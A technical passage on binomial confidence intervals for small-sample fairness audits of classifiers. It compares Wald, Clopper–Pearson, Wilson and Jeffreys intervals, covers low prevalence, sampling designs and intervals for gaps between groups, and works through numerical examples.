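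$$B(0.025;\ x+\tfrac12,\ n-x+\tfrac12) \quad \text{to} \quad B(0.975;\ x+\tfrac12,\ n-x+\tfrac12)$$

As an exception, Brown and colleagues set the lower limit to 0 when x = 0 and the upper limit to 1 when x = n, for reasons given in the last part of this section.

The beta formulas also show how the Clopper–Pearson interval relates to Bayesian ones. A flat prior adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. The lower Clopper–Pearson limit keeps only the failure and the upper limit keeps only the success, so each limit includes one imaginary case that pulls it outwards. Thulin calls the interval the flat-prior interval with the prior information removed, and Bowyer and colleagues repeat the description, but each limit removes only half of that information. The Jeffreys prior adds half a case of each kind to both limits, and the Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson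 interval.

Brown and colleagues present the Jeffreys interval as an approximation to the mid-P interval. Their argument uses a formula that averages two beta quantiles to get the mid-P limit. Thulin points out that this formula is wrong, because the inverse of a sum of functions is not the sum of their inverses. For one success in 20, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.209, close to the Jeffreys limit of 0.211, but solving the mid-P equation gives 0.223. The Jeffreys and mid-P intervals are still similar at most counts, though mid-P is a little wider in this example.

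### Results for 0 and 19 out of 20

The table compares the methods on two plausible results from an audit of a small group. The last column gives each method's coverage at a true rate of 0.95, the earlier example in which the Wald interval failed badly.

| Interval | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | Coverage at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 to 0 | 0.854 to 1.046 | 0.639 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 0.168 | 0.751 to 0.999 | 0.984 |
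| Mid-P | 0 to 0.139 | 0.777 to 0.997 | 0.984 |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.161 | 0.764 to 0.991 | 0.925 |
| Agresti–Coull | −0.029 to 0.190 | 0.746 to 1.009 | 0.984 |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 0.117 | 0.789 to 0.995 | 0.984 |
| Flat prior, equal tails | 0.001 to 0.161 | 0.762 to 0.988 | 0.925 |

For 19 out of 20, every alternative has a lower limit between 0.75 and 0.79, well below the Wald interval's 0.854. The choice among the alternatives matters more for 0 out of 20, where their upper limits range from 0.117 to 0.190.

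Excluding the Wald interval, the last column contains only two coverage values, 0.925 and 0.984. They differ by the 6% probability of 17 hits, a result for which Wilson's interval ends at 0.948 and just misses the true rate. No method whose limits rise with the number of hits can have coverage between these two values here, so a single true rate is a poor basis for ranking methods. At an error rate of 0.118, for example, the Jeffreys interval has a coverage of only 89.5%, because its upper limit after no errors is just below 0.118, while Clopper–Pearson has a coverage of 97.6%.

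### The rule of three

When a sample of n cases contains no errors, a common shortcut puts the upper 95% limit for the error rate at 3/n. It comes from asking which true rate would make an error-free sample just 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = -2.996 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. With 20 cases, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.15, while the exact solution is 0.139. With 300 cases, it gives 0.01. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of 1 − 3/n for a perfect score.

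The rule is one-sided and allows a 5% chance that the limit is too low. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5%, and Agresti and Coull give the corresponding approximation as 3.69/n. The Clopper–Pearson limit in the table is therefore 0.168. The mid-P limit equals the one-sided exact limit of 0.139, because halving the probability of zero errors has the same effect as doubling the 2.5% to 5%.

An auditor should choose between the two-sided interval and the one-sided limit before seeing the data. Switching from a two-sided interval to the rule of three when no errors turn up can lower coverage below 95%, even though the lower limit is zero anyway, because the chances of missing the true rate on each side add up. With 20 cases and a true rate of 0.14, a procedure that uses Clopper–Pearson limits but switches to the one-sided exact limit after zero errors has a coverage of about 93.6%.

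### Guaranteed or average coverage

Statisticians have long disputed whether the Wilson interval is better than the exact Clopper–Pearson interval. Agresti and Coull prefer the Wilson interval. They argue that most people who use a 95% interval think of its average performance over many problems, not its performance at the worst possible true rate. The Wilson interval is better by that standard. With 20 cases, its coverage is between 93% and 97% over 79% of the range of true rates, compared with 30% for Clopper–Pearson. Its coverage falls below 90% over only 1% of the range. Brown and colleagues agree, and call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative".

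Several statisticians objected in the comments printed with Brown and colleagues' article. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta disagreed that coverage above the nominal level is as bad as coverage below it. They also argued that the unnecessary width comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, not from guaranteeing at least the nominal coverage. Other exact methods invert a single two-sided test without fixing 2.5% for each tail. With 25 cases, the two they examined gave shorter intervals on average than Wilson's method for true rates below 0.1 or above 0.9. At a rate of 0.5, where the comparison was least favourable, their intervals were only 0.025 longer than the Jeffreys interval.

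Brown and colleagues replied that these intervals can be 8% or 10% longer than the Jeffreys or Wilson intervals, which they did not consider negligible. They also argued that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a strict coverage guarantee implies more precision than the model has. Thulin answered that the binomial model, unlike most, often describes the data accurately. That is true for a random sample of separate people, but if the data include repeated encounters with the same patient, the guarantee no longer holds, even with an exact formula.

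The shorter exact intervals have odd properties. Thulin notes that with the Blyth–Still–Casella interval, the shortest of them, the 90% interval can extend outside the 95% interval for the same data. Sterne's interval sometimes consists of two separate pieces. An auditor would have trouble explaining either property to a court or a regulator. Clopper–Pearson intervals have neither problem, and some regulators require exact intervals.

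Average coverage also depends on how the error rates are weighted. Agresti and Coull mainly used a uniform distribution, which gives an error rate of 50% as much weight as one of 1%. They report similar results for a distribution concentrated around 10%. But an audit usually concerns one classifier with one fixed error rate in each group. If coverage dips at that rate, good coverage for other classifiers does not help the people relying on the audit.

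The purpose of the audit can largely determine which interval to use. Suppose a buyer accepts a system only if the upper 95% limit for its false positive rate is at most 1%. With the one-sided exact limit, a system with no false positives needs 299 actual negatives to pass, and a system whose true rate is just above 1% passes at most 5% of the time. With a one-sided Jeffreys limit, about 190 error-free cases are enough, but such a system would pass almost 15% of the time. The exact limit's guarantee is worth the additional cases here, because the buyer uses the limit to avoid accepting such systems. The one-sided Wilson limit performs very poorly, according to Thulin, because the two-sided version gets its good coverage partly from errors on the two sides that cancel out.

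Readers of a report on how a system performs in many groups need intervals that contain the true rate about 95% of the time and are no wider than necessary. This favours Wilson, Jeffreys or mid-P intervals. Using Clopper–Pearson intervals throughout would make the estimates for small groups look even less certain than they are.

Wide intervals can also lead an auditor to miss breaches. Suppose a contract allows a false positive rate of 2.5%, and the auditor reports a breach only when the whole two-sided interval lies above it. Group B had three false positives among 30 actual negatives. The Jeffreys interval, 0.029 to 0.243, shows a breach, but the Clopper–Pearson interval, 0.021 to 0.265, does not. However, a system with a true rate of exactly 2.5% would have three or more false positives in 3.8% of such audits, and an auditor using the Jeffreys interval would wrongly report a breach each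 time. The lower limit is supposed to be too high only 2.5% of the time. The guaranteed coverage of the Clopper–Pearson interval protects the operator from false accusations, but the breaches it misses harm the people whom the system wrongly flags.

### Simulated benchmarks

Bowyer and colleagues brought this comparison into machine learning with an article on language model benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies and, for each one, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They computed every interval at 100 nominal levels from 80% to 99.5% and repeated the procedure five times. The Wald interval's average coverage of 92.5% with 100 cases, mentioned earlier, comes from these simulations and is close to the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull calculated in 1998. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the data, also had coverage below the nominal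 level. The paper recommends the Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a flat prior, which stayed close to the nominal level even with very few questions, and finds the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide.

The result for the Bayesian interval is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main experiment drew the true accuracies from a uniform distribution between zero and one, which is the prior that the interval assumes. Among all simulated datasets with seven correct answers out of ten, for example, the true accuracies follow the posterior distribution for that count, so a 95% credible interval contains 95% of them. The same is true of every other count. Average coverage must therefore equal the nominal level for any number of questions, and the simulation only confirms that the code works. This argument does not apply to the Wilson interval, which uses no prior, so its good average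 coverage is a real finding.

Bowyer and colleagues test what happens when the prior is wrong by keeping the flat prior for the analysis but drawing the true accuracies from three narrower distributions, centred on 0.5, 0.83 and 0.17. The credible intervals were too wide, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. They also fixed the accuracy at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, with 3,000 datasets for each value, and describe the behaviour as much the same.

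These checks barely test extreme rates, because the three distributions give almost no weight to accuracies near zero or one. The flat-prior interval is also not always too wide. By exact calculation, its coverage at a true accuracy of 0.95 is 85.7% with three questions and 91.4% with ten. Its coverage averages 95% over the uniform distribution only because it is higher at other accuracies.

Another of their experiments tested cases that were not independent. Questions came in clusters, such as several questions about one passage, and the model's accuracy varied between clusters. An audit with several records per person has the same structure. Neither Wilson nor Clopper–Pearson intervals reached their nominal coverage, and correcting the standard error for clustering did not help enough in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage. This comparison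 again favoured the Bayesian model because it assumed the distribution that generated the data, but its coverage stayed close to nominal when the overall accuracies came from a different distribution.

### Credible intervals after zero events

An equal-tailed 95% credible interval excludes the lowest 2.5% of the posterior probability, even when the data contain no events. With a flat prior, the interval after zero errors in 20 cases runs from 0.0012 to 0.161. It excludes an error rate of zero, although the data provide no evidence against that rate. Intervals after one or more errors start higher, so no possible interval contains a true error rate below 0.0012, and coverage at those rates is zero.

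The lower limit after zero events is about 0.025/n, so larger samples shrink the range of affected rates but do not remove it. Suppose a classifier's false positive rate is 1 in 10,000 and the audit includes 200 actual negatives. The interval after zero false positives starts at 0.000126, so every possible audit result gives an interval that excludes the true rate. Averaging coverage uniformly over all true rates mostly hides this failure, because such small rates get almost no weight. By symmetry, the interval after n events in n cases excludes a true rate of one.

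The Jeffreys interval would have the same fault, but its lower limit after zero errors in 20 cases is only about 0.00002. This is why Brown and colleagues replace that limit with zero, and the upper limit after a perfect score with one. Coverage still drops sharply near the two ends, because the upper limit after zero events is too small. They therefore propose a modified Jeffreys interval that takes this limit from Clopper–Pearson:

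$$U(0) = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}, \qquad L(n) = 0.025^{1/n}$$

They also set the lower limit to zero after one event, and the upper limit to one after n − 1 events. All other limits stay the same. For 0 out of 20, the interval widens from 0–0.117 to 0–0.168, and for 19 out of 20, from 0.789–0.995 to 0.789–1. At the error rate of 0.118, coverage rises from 89.5% to 97.6%.

The correction improves coverage but weakens the Bayesian interpretation. With 0 errors out of 20, the modified interval runs from 0 to 0.168 and holds about 99.4% of the Jeffreys posterior, so it is no longer a 95% credible interval. The change after a single event is harder to justify, because one observed error rules out an error rate of exactly zero, yet the modified interval includes zero. In their reply to the comments, Brown and colleagues admit that they see no fundamental motivation for the correction. A Bayesian analyst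 could instead report the shortest interval that holds 95% of the posterior. With a flat prior and 0 errors out of 20, it runs from 0 to 0.133. Brown and colleagues decided against such intervals for the Jeffreys prior because they are harder to compute and have worse coverage than the equal-tailed version.

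## How prevalence and group size limit the usable cases

The intervals so far are calculated from a count and a known denominator. Two easily confused conditions can make such an interval uninformative or misleading. A rate near zero or one skews the distribution of the count, so the interval is lopsided and the normal approximation fails. When prevalence is near zero or one, a denominator contains few cases, so the interval is wide whatever the rate is.

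If an audit finds five false positives among 5,000 actual negatives, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval for the false positive rate runs from 0.0003 to 0.0023. The upper limit is about twice as far from the estimate as the lower limit, but the whole interval is only 0.2 percentage points wide. With two hits among four actual positives, the interval for the true positive rate is symmetric but runs from 0.07 to 0.93, which is too wide to be of much use. A better formula can correct for a skewed count, but narrowing the second interval requires more actual positives.

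### Which denominator runs short

In a group of n cases with prevalence φ and selection rate s, the expected denominators are:

| Rate | Expected denominator | Runs short when |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, accuracy | n | the group is small |
| True positive rate | nφ | prevalence is low |
| False positive rate | n(1 − φ) | prevalence is high |
| Precision | ns | the selection rate is low |

The variance of each estimate is roughly p(1 − p) divided by its expected denominator, where p is the rate being estimated. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* derives these variances for planning, but its printed formula for precision mistakenly uses the true positive rate in place of precision.

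*Same Model, Different People* includes tasks where high prevalence or a low selection rate limits the usable cases. In its mortgage data, 90% of the 69,370 test applications are positives, which leaves only about 6,800 negatives for estimating the false positive rates of all groups. In its employment data, the prevalence is 45%, but one language model selected only 0.094% of 75,763 people, so the precision estimates for all groups share about 71 cases. The true positive rate has a denominator of more than 34,000, but it cannot exceed about 0.2%, so the difficulty there is the skewed distribution of the true positive count.

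The study compares error rates only for groups with at least 100 records, 30 actual positives and 30 actual negatives. These minimums don't depend on how well the classifier did on each group, so they don't distort the rates as a minimum number of observed errors would. But 30 positives are too few for a precise estimate. With 31 positives and a true positive rate near one half, the 95% Wilson interval is still about 0.33 wide. In the diabetes data, a change in numerical precision reduced the number of detected cases from 11 to 10 of 43 in one group and from 200 to 199 of 1,731 in another, which raised the p-value for the difference between the groups' detection rates from 0.005 to 0.018.

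### A group with four expected positives

If an audit covers 2,000 cases, one group makes up 10% of them and the prevalence is 2%, the group has 200 members and the auditor can expect four actual positives among them. The chance of finding none is 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or about 1.8%, and the chance of at most two is 24%.

If a group of 200 people has four actual positives and the classifier detects them all, the exact interval for the true positive rate runs from 0.025<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 0.40, to 1. The data are therefore compatible with a classifier that misses more than half of the group's positives. The same group would give a fairly precise false positive rate. With ten false positives among the 196 actual negatives, the Wilson interval is 0.028 to 0.091.

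An imperfect classifier will also often get a perfect result. If the true positive rate is 0.80, each member of the group has a probability of 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 of being a missed positive. The chance of no missed positives among 200 people is 0.996<sup>200</sup>, or 45%. Subtracting the 1.8% of audits with no positives leaves a 43% chance that the measured true positive rate is 100%.

### Denominators that vary by chance

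Because the number of actual positives, P, is itself binomial in an ordinary random sample, the measured rate follows a mixture of binomials, one for each value of P. For a true positive rate t, the probability that the measured rate is at most r, given that there is at least one positive, is

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-\varphi)^n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\binom{n}{d}\varphi^d(1-\varphi)^{n-d}\sum_{x=0}^{\lfloor rd\rfloor}\binom{d}{x}t^x(1-t)^{d-x}$$

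The outer sum weights each possible denominator d by its probability, and the inner sum is the probability of a low enough count of hits given d. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula without the fraction in front. Its sum starts at one positive and leaves out the undefined case, so the probabilities add up to less than one.

Across samples with at least one positive, the measured rate averages exactly t, the true rate. Its variance is t(1 − t) times the average of 1/P, where P is the number of positives, and this average is larger than one divided by the average of P. For 200 cases at 2% prevalence, the average of 1/P is 0.33, but the usual planning formula uses 1/4 and so understates the variance by about a quarter.

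The mixture is the right tool for estimating, before data collection, how informative a planned sample is likely to be. Once the data are collected, the interval should use the observed denominator, which is the number of positives. That number depends on the prevalence and gives no information about how well the classifier detects positives, but it determines how precise the estimate is. An interval averaged over all possible denominators would be too wide for an audit with nine positives and too narrow for an audit with only one.

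Conditioning on the denominator is not valid if the results influenced when sampling stopped. For example, an auditor who labels cases until the fifth missed positive appears has fixed the number of misses, so the number of hits does not follow a binomial distribution.

### When the denominator is zero

If a group has no actual positives, its true positive rate cannot be estimated. Recording the rate as 0 or 1 would imply that the classifier misses every positive or finds every one. The only interval with guaranteed coverage is 0 to 1. A flat prior gives a 95% credible interval of 0.025 to 0.975, but this only restates the prior.

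The auditor should report the group's true positive rate as undefined, along with the group's size and its count of zero positives. The 200 cases still give an exact upper confidence limit of 1.8% for prevalence. The gap in true positive rates can't be estimated either. If the rate elsewhere is 0.80, the gap could be anything from −0.80 to +0.20. Dropping the group without reporting it can make the largest gap in the audit look smaller than it is.

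Briscoe and colleagues count how many of the possible confusion matrices leave each metric undefined. A group's n cases can be divided among the four cells in (n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)/6 ways. If the group has no actual positives, every case is either a false positive or a true negative, so only n + 1 divisions are possible. The table also includes two formulas for F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between labels and predictions.

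| Metric | Undefined tables | With n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| F1 as 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) | 1 | 1 |
| True positive rate, false positive rate, precision | n + 1 | 11 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 4n | 40 |
| F1 as the harmonic mean of precision and true positive rate | (n + 2)(n + 1)/2 | 66 |
| All possible tables | (n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)/6 | 286 |

The share of tables in which a metric is undefined differs from the probability that it is undefined. At n = 10, the true positive rate is undefined in 11 of 286 tables, or 3.8%, but at 2% prevalence the probability of getting one of those tables is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 82%. At n = 200, the share falls to about 0.015%, while the probability is still 1.8%. The two would match if every table were equally likely, but they are not for a classifier and a population with fixed rates. Programmers can use the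 counts to see which formulas can fail, but an auditor needs the probability.

### Uneven scores and help from a larger group

A rate with a small denominator can take only a few values, and these change irregularly as cases are added, which Briscoe and colleagues call jaggedness. Suppose the true positive rate is 0.80 in a large group, and an audit allows a gap of at most 0.05. A small group with three positives must fail, because the nearest possible rates are 0.67 and 1. It can pass with four, five or six positives, but must fail again with seven, because 5/7 is 0.71 and 6/7 is 0.86. Briscoe and colleagues describe such effects as bias induced by sample size, but the true positive rate is not biased in the usual statistical sense, since its average over samples with at least one positive equals the true value.

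The paper proposes a test called MATCH (Metric Alignment Trial for Checking Homogeneity) to judge whether a small group's score is unusual. The test calculates the probability that a group with the same rates as a reference group would score at or below the observed score. For accuracy or the selection rate, this is a binomial probability. With 100 cases and a reference rate of 0.75, for example, the probability of a rate of 0.80 or lower is about 90%. For the true positive rate, the test uses the mixture of binomials.

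The test treats the reference group's rates as known, which is reasonable only if that group is very large. The paper leaves uncertainty in those rates to future work. The mixture also uses the reference group's prevalence, which can mislead when the tested group's prevalence differs. Suppose the reference group has a prevalence of 10% and a true positive rate of 0.80, and a group of 200 has only four positives, of which the classifier detects two. Under the mixture, the expected number of positives is about 20, and the probability of a true positive rate of one half or less is 0.3%. Using the observed denominator of four avoids this error and gives a probability of 18%.

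The other proposal, cross-prior smoothing, changes the estimate itself. It multiplies the reference group's four cell shares by a constant λ, adds the results to the small group's cell counts and rescales the total to its original size. In the running example, with λ = 10 and group A as the reference, this adds three imaginary cases to group B's ten actual positives and raises its hits from 6 to 8.4 before rescaling. B's true positive rate rises from 0.60 to 8.4/13 = 0.65, and the gap to A shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15.

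Briscoe and colleagues tested the smoothing on census income data and on COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use to predict reoffending. They drew a million samples from each of ten groups at every size from 5 to 150 and compared the estimates with the rates in the full group. Smoothing reduced the mean squared error for all 15 metrics they tried. Values of λ between 5 and 20 worked well, while values of 40 or more tended to do worse than 10. They recommend a reference group of at least 100 cases.

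Part of the improvement may arise because the paper added a tiny constant to every cell of the unsmoothed tables, which turns an undefined true positive rate (one with no positives) into 0.5. A more serious problem for fairness audits is that the remaining errors favor finding no gap. By the paper's formula, smoothing moves each cell share toward the reference group's by a fraction λ/(n + λ) of the difference, so it tends to hide real gaps, especially in the smallest groups. The paper defends the method with the results for Black defendants in COMPAS, which have drawn the most controversy. But by its rounded figures, the true positive rate is about 0.21 for them and 0.19 for everyone else, so there was little gap to hide. Smoothing can improve the estimate of a single group's rate, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether that rate differs from the reference group's.

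### The smallest group that can show a disparity

Some groups are too small to show a disadvantage even if the system rejects every member. Suppose the population's rejection rate is r, known precisely. If the system treats the group like everyone else, it rejects all m members with probability r<sup>m</sup>. A two-sided test at the 5% level allows 2.5% for each direction, so the group must satisfy

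$$r^m \le 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.025}{\ln r}$$

| Share rejected in the population | Smallest group, all rejected |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 |
| 70% | 11 |
| 80% | 17 |
| 90% | 36 |
| 95% | 72 |
| 99% | 368 |

Ferrara and colleagues, who chart these limits for selection rate gaps, give a minimum group size of 35 for a population in which 90% are rejected. Their Bayesian test for small groups, which uses a flat prior, already detects a disparity at that size. A strict exact test needs 36 members, because 0.9<sup>35</sup> is 0.02503, just above 0.025.

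The choice of test matters more in another of their examples, which has a group of ten and a population rejection rate of 30%. They find that six rejections are enough to show a difference, because the flat-prior interval for six out of ten starts at 0.31, just above 0.30. An exact test requires seven, because a fairly treated group would have six or more rejections 4.7% of the time, almost twice the 2.5% allowed.

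The limit is very different for favourable treatment. When 90% of the population is rejected, two members are enough to show that a group is favoured if both are selected, because the probability of that is only 1% at the population's selection rate.

An audit can still easily miss a disparity in a group that reaches the minimum size. If a group of 36 has a selection rate of 5%, half the population's 10%, the chance that all 36 are rejected is only 16%. The audit detects the disparity only in that case, so it would miss it 84% of the time.

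For the true positive rate, the same calculation counts actual positives instead of all group members. If the classifier catches 80% of positives elsewhere, three positives, all missed, are enough to indicate a lower rate in the group, because the probability of missing all three at an 80% rate is 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.008. At 2% prevalence, a group needs about 150 members to expect three positives.

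Subdividing groups can quickly reduce the number of positives in each. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested *KAISEN*, an audit procedure, on synthetic cohorts of 12,000 patients each. In the test data, the smallest racial group had nine positives on average, the smallest combination of race and insurance had three, and the smallest combination of income and race had fewer than one. These two sets of combinations had the largest measured gaps in the audit, averaging 0.70 and 0.64, but with so few cases, chance alone can produce a large difference between the highest and lowest of a dozen rates.

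For each comparison, Roy and colleagues estimated the smallest gap that the audit had an 80% chance of detecting. For race combined with insurance, this was 1.02, although the gap between two rates cannot exceed 1. The estimate is not a strict limit, because it uses a normal approximation and assumes that both groups have as few positives as the smallest group, but it shows that the audit had too few positives for this comparison. For age, the measured gap of 0.11 was not significant for any of 16 simulated diseases, but the smallest detectable gap was 0.33. Roy and colleagues conclude that such an audit cannot distinguish a lack of disparity from a lack of data. They recommend reporting the number of positives in the smallest group next to every gap.

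### Sampling more of the rare cases

When positives are rare, a random sample must be large to include enough of them. According to *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, a medical study at 5% prevalence needs 26,580 people, of whom only 1,329 would be positives, to estimate a true positive rate of 70% with an interval 0.05 wide. Stratified sampling divides the population into parts and samples more heavily from those that contain the scarce cases. How the auditor divides the population determines which metrics then need reweighting.

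| Cases sampled by | Valid without weights | Needs weights |
|---|---|---|
| Group | all rates within a group | rates for all groups combined |
| Group and true label | true and false positive rates | selection rate, accuracy, precision |
| Group and prediction | precision | true and false positive rates, accuracy |

Sampling by group is the simplest design. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* recommends Neyman allocation, which divides the sample in proportion to the standard deviation of the metric in each group. In its example, an income model selects 44% of white people and 35% of Black people, who make up 7% of the data. The standard deviations are similar, so about half the sample should be Black. With that split, the audit needs 855 people for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A simple random sample would need about 3,350 under the same formula.

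Sampling by group does not solve the problem of low prevalence within a group. For that, the auditor can add known positives. The evaluation reported in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a test for several respiratory infections at once, assumed an average prevalence of 10%. On that assumption, measuring the true positive rate required 1,383 participants and measuring the true negative rate only 82. Because some infections would be much rarer than the average, the protocol allowed for adding archived and artificially prepared specimens. Such additions leave the true positive rate valid only if the added positives are as hard to detect as ordinary ones. To recover precision from an enriched sample, the auditor needs the prevalence from another source:

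$$\text{precision} = \frac{\varphi t}{\varphi t + (1-\varphi) f}$$

where f is the false positive rate. Any uncertainty in the prevalence carries over to the result.

The true labels are often unknown until someone pays to have the cases checked, but the classifier's prediction is available for every case, so the auditor can sample by prediction. Suppose a moderation system flags 200 of a group's 10,000 comments. Reviewers check 100 flagged comments and find 60 violations, then check 100 unflagged ones and find one. Each flagged comment they check represents two flagged comments, and each unflagged one represents 98 unflagged comments. The estimated number of violations is therefore 120 among flagged comments and 98 among unflagged ones, which gives an estimated true positive rate of 120/218 = 0.55. Without these weights, the estimate would be 60/61 = 0.98.

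The large weights make this estimate sensitive to small changes in the counts. If the reviewers had found no violations in the unflagged sample, the estimated true positive rate would be 1, and if they had found two, it would be 0.38. The binomial intervals of the previous section do not apply to a weighted ratio like this one. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* points out that the estimate is also biased, because it is a ratio of estimated quantities.

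Dividing items more finely by classifier score can make estimates more precise. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes sorting comments into bins by classifier score and checking more of them in the bins where violations are neither very rare nor very common. Human reviewers decide every label, so a poor classifier makes the design less efficient but does not bias the estimated number of violations. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated a similar design for finding passages about rare topics, with 60 cases from each of ten score ranges. The design reduced the spread of the estimated true positive rate from 0.034 under random sampling to 0.014, but reduced the spread of estimated precision only from 0.045 to 0.036.

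Other designs choose individual cases with unequal probabilities and correct for this with weights. In *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), these methods converged much faster than random or stratified sampling on five of six datasets with very rare positives. The gains were smaller for accuracy, whose denominator includes every case. A fairness audit has to apply any of these designs within each group, because otherwise most of the additional positives will come from the largest group.

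## Intervals for the difference between two groups

The intervals so far describe a rate in one group, but fairness criteria compare groups. Suppose a hiring tool selects 40 of 200 applicants from a large group and none of 12 from a small one. The gap in selection rates, small group minus large, is −0.20. An auditor wants to know which population gaps are compatible with these counts, and whether zero is one of them.

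### Overlapping intervals

The confidence intervals for two groups' rates can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero, so the common shortcut of checking for overlap can mislead. For example, if 60 of 200 people are selected in one group and 80 of 200 in the other, the Wilson intervals for the two rates are 0.24 to 0.37 and 0.33 to 0.47, which overlap. Newcombe's method, described below, gives a 95% interval for the difference of 0.007 to 0.191, which excludes zero.

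The shortcut fails because it assumes that both estimates are off by a large amount in opposite directions at once, which rarely happens with independent groups. Two Wald intervals separate only when the estimates differ by more than 1.96(SE<sub>1</sub> + SE<sub>2</sub>), where SE is a group's standard error. The standard error of the gap is smaller than that sum, so its interval excludes zero as soon as the difference exceeds

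$$1.96\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$$

If the two groups have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals separate when the observed gap exceeds 3.92 standard errors, while the standard test finds a difference above 2.77. An auditor who waits for the intervals to separate would therefore raise a false alarm in only about 0.6% of audits without a true gap, instead of 5%, but would miss more of the real gaps. *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap* (Schenker and Gentleman, 2001) showed that, in large samples, the standard test also finds a difference whenever the intervals do not overlap, but may or may not find one when they do.

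*Decoupling visualization and testing when presenting confidence intervals* (2025) describes research that looks for a confidence level at which checking whether two intervals overlap gives the same result as the test. For equal standard errors that level is about 83%. For groups of 12 and 200 with similar rates it is about 90%, so no single level suits every pair of groups in a chart. Wang recommends computing an interval for the difference between the groups, which also indicates how large the difference may be.

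### The Wald interval for a gap

The textbook interval adds the two estimated variances:

$$\hat p_1 - \hat p_2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}$$

In the hiring example, the small group's term is zero because nobody in it was selected. The standard error of 0.028 therefore comes entirely from the large group, and the interval is −0.26 to −0.14. This interval excludes zero and so appears to prove a disparity, but it would be the same if the small group had contained only one rejected applicant. With no selections in the small group, the Wald interval excludes zero if the tool selects at least four of the 200 people in the large group.

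If the tool selected 20% of both groups, the true standard error of the gap would be 0.119, more than four times the estimate. A sample with none of 12 selected would occur in 6.9% of audits. Summed over all possible results, the Wald interval's coverage would be about 91%. Most of its errors would wrongly show a disadvantage for the small group, which would happen in 7.6% of audits, three times the intended 2.5%.

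Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) point out in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions* that the interval shrinks to a single point at zero when nobody in either group is selected. The estimated variance is too small on average even when there are no zero counts. Mohammed (2026) shows in *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval* that the shortfall is exactly 1/n of each group's variance, or about 8% for a group of 12.

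### Replacements for the Wald interval

The variance of the measured gap depends on both rates, not only on the difference between them. The true gap is zero whether both groups have a true rate of 0.50 or 0.05, but the variance is more than five times as large at 0.50. Any method for the gap therefore has to deal with the general level of the rates as a nuisance parameter. Mohammed observes that the main methods differ in how they do this.

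In *Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions*, Agresti and Caffo (2000) add one success and one failure to each group and then use the Wald formula. The hiring rates become 1/14 and 41/202, and the interval is −0.28 to +0.01. They meant the method for elementary courses and do not claim that it is optimal.

Robert Newcombe's method of 1998 combines the Wilson intervals of the two groups. If these run from l<sub>1</sub> to u<sub>1</sub> and from l<sub>2</sub> to u<sub>2</sub>, the limits for the gap are

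$$L = \hat p_1 - \hat p_2 - \sqrt{(\hat p_1 - l_1)^2 + (u_2 - \hat p_2)^2}$$

$$U = \hat p_1 - \hat p_2 + \sqrt{(u_1 - \hat p_1)^2 + (\hat p_2 - l_2)^2}$$

The Wilson interval is 0 to 0.242 for the small group and 0.150 to 0.261 for the large one. The true gap would be higher than the measured −0.20 if the small group's true rate were above 0 or the large group's were below 0.20. The upper limit therefore uses the distances from the measured rates to the small group's upper Wilson limit (0.242) and the large group's lower one (0.050). These combine to 0.247, which gives an upper limit of +0.05. The lower limit uses only the large group's distance of 0.061, because the small group's rate cannot fall below zero, and is −0.26.

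The method of Olli Miettinen and Markku Nurminen inverts a score test. For each candidate gap Δ, it finds the two rates p̃<sub>1</sub> and p̃<sub>2</sub> that differ by Δ and make the observed counts most probable. These rates supply the standard error:

$$T(\Delta) = \frac{\hat p_1 - \hat p_2 - \Delta}{\sqrt{\left(\dfrac{\tilde p_1(1-\tilde p_1)}{n_1} + \dfrac{\tilde p_2(1-\tilde p_2)}{n_2}\right)\dfrac{N}{N-1}}}$$

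where N is the total number of people. The interval contains every Δ for which T lies between −1.96 and 1.96. For a gap of zero, both rates are 40/212, or 0.19, and T is −1.72, so zero stays in. The limits come out at −0.26 and +0.05, almost the same as Newcombe's.

One Bayesian method draws pairs of rates from the two posterior distributions and calculates the interval from their differences, as Bowyer and colleagues recommend for comparing two models on small benchmarks. Mohammed's own method is at the opposite extreme from Wald because it uses the largest variance that each candidate gap allows. For a gap of zero, that is the variance when both groups have a selection rate of one half.

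| Method | Treatment of the unknown rates | Interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | observed rates | −0.26 to −0.14 |
| Agresti–Caffo | observed rates after adding four imaginary cases | −0.28 to +0.01 |
| Newcombe | limits of the two Wilson intervals | −0.26 to +0.05 |
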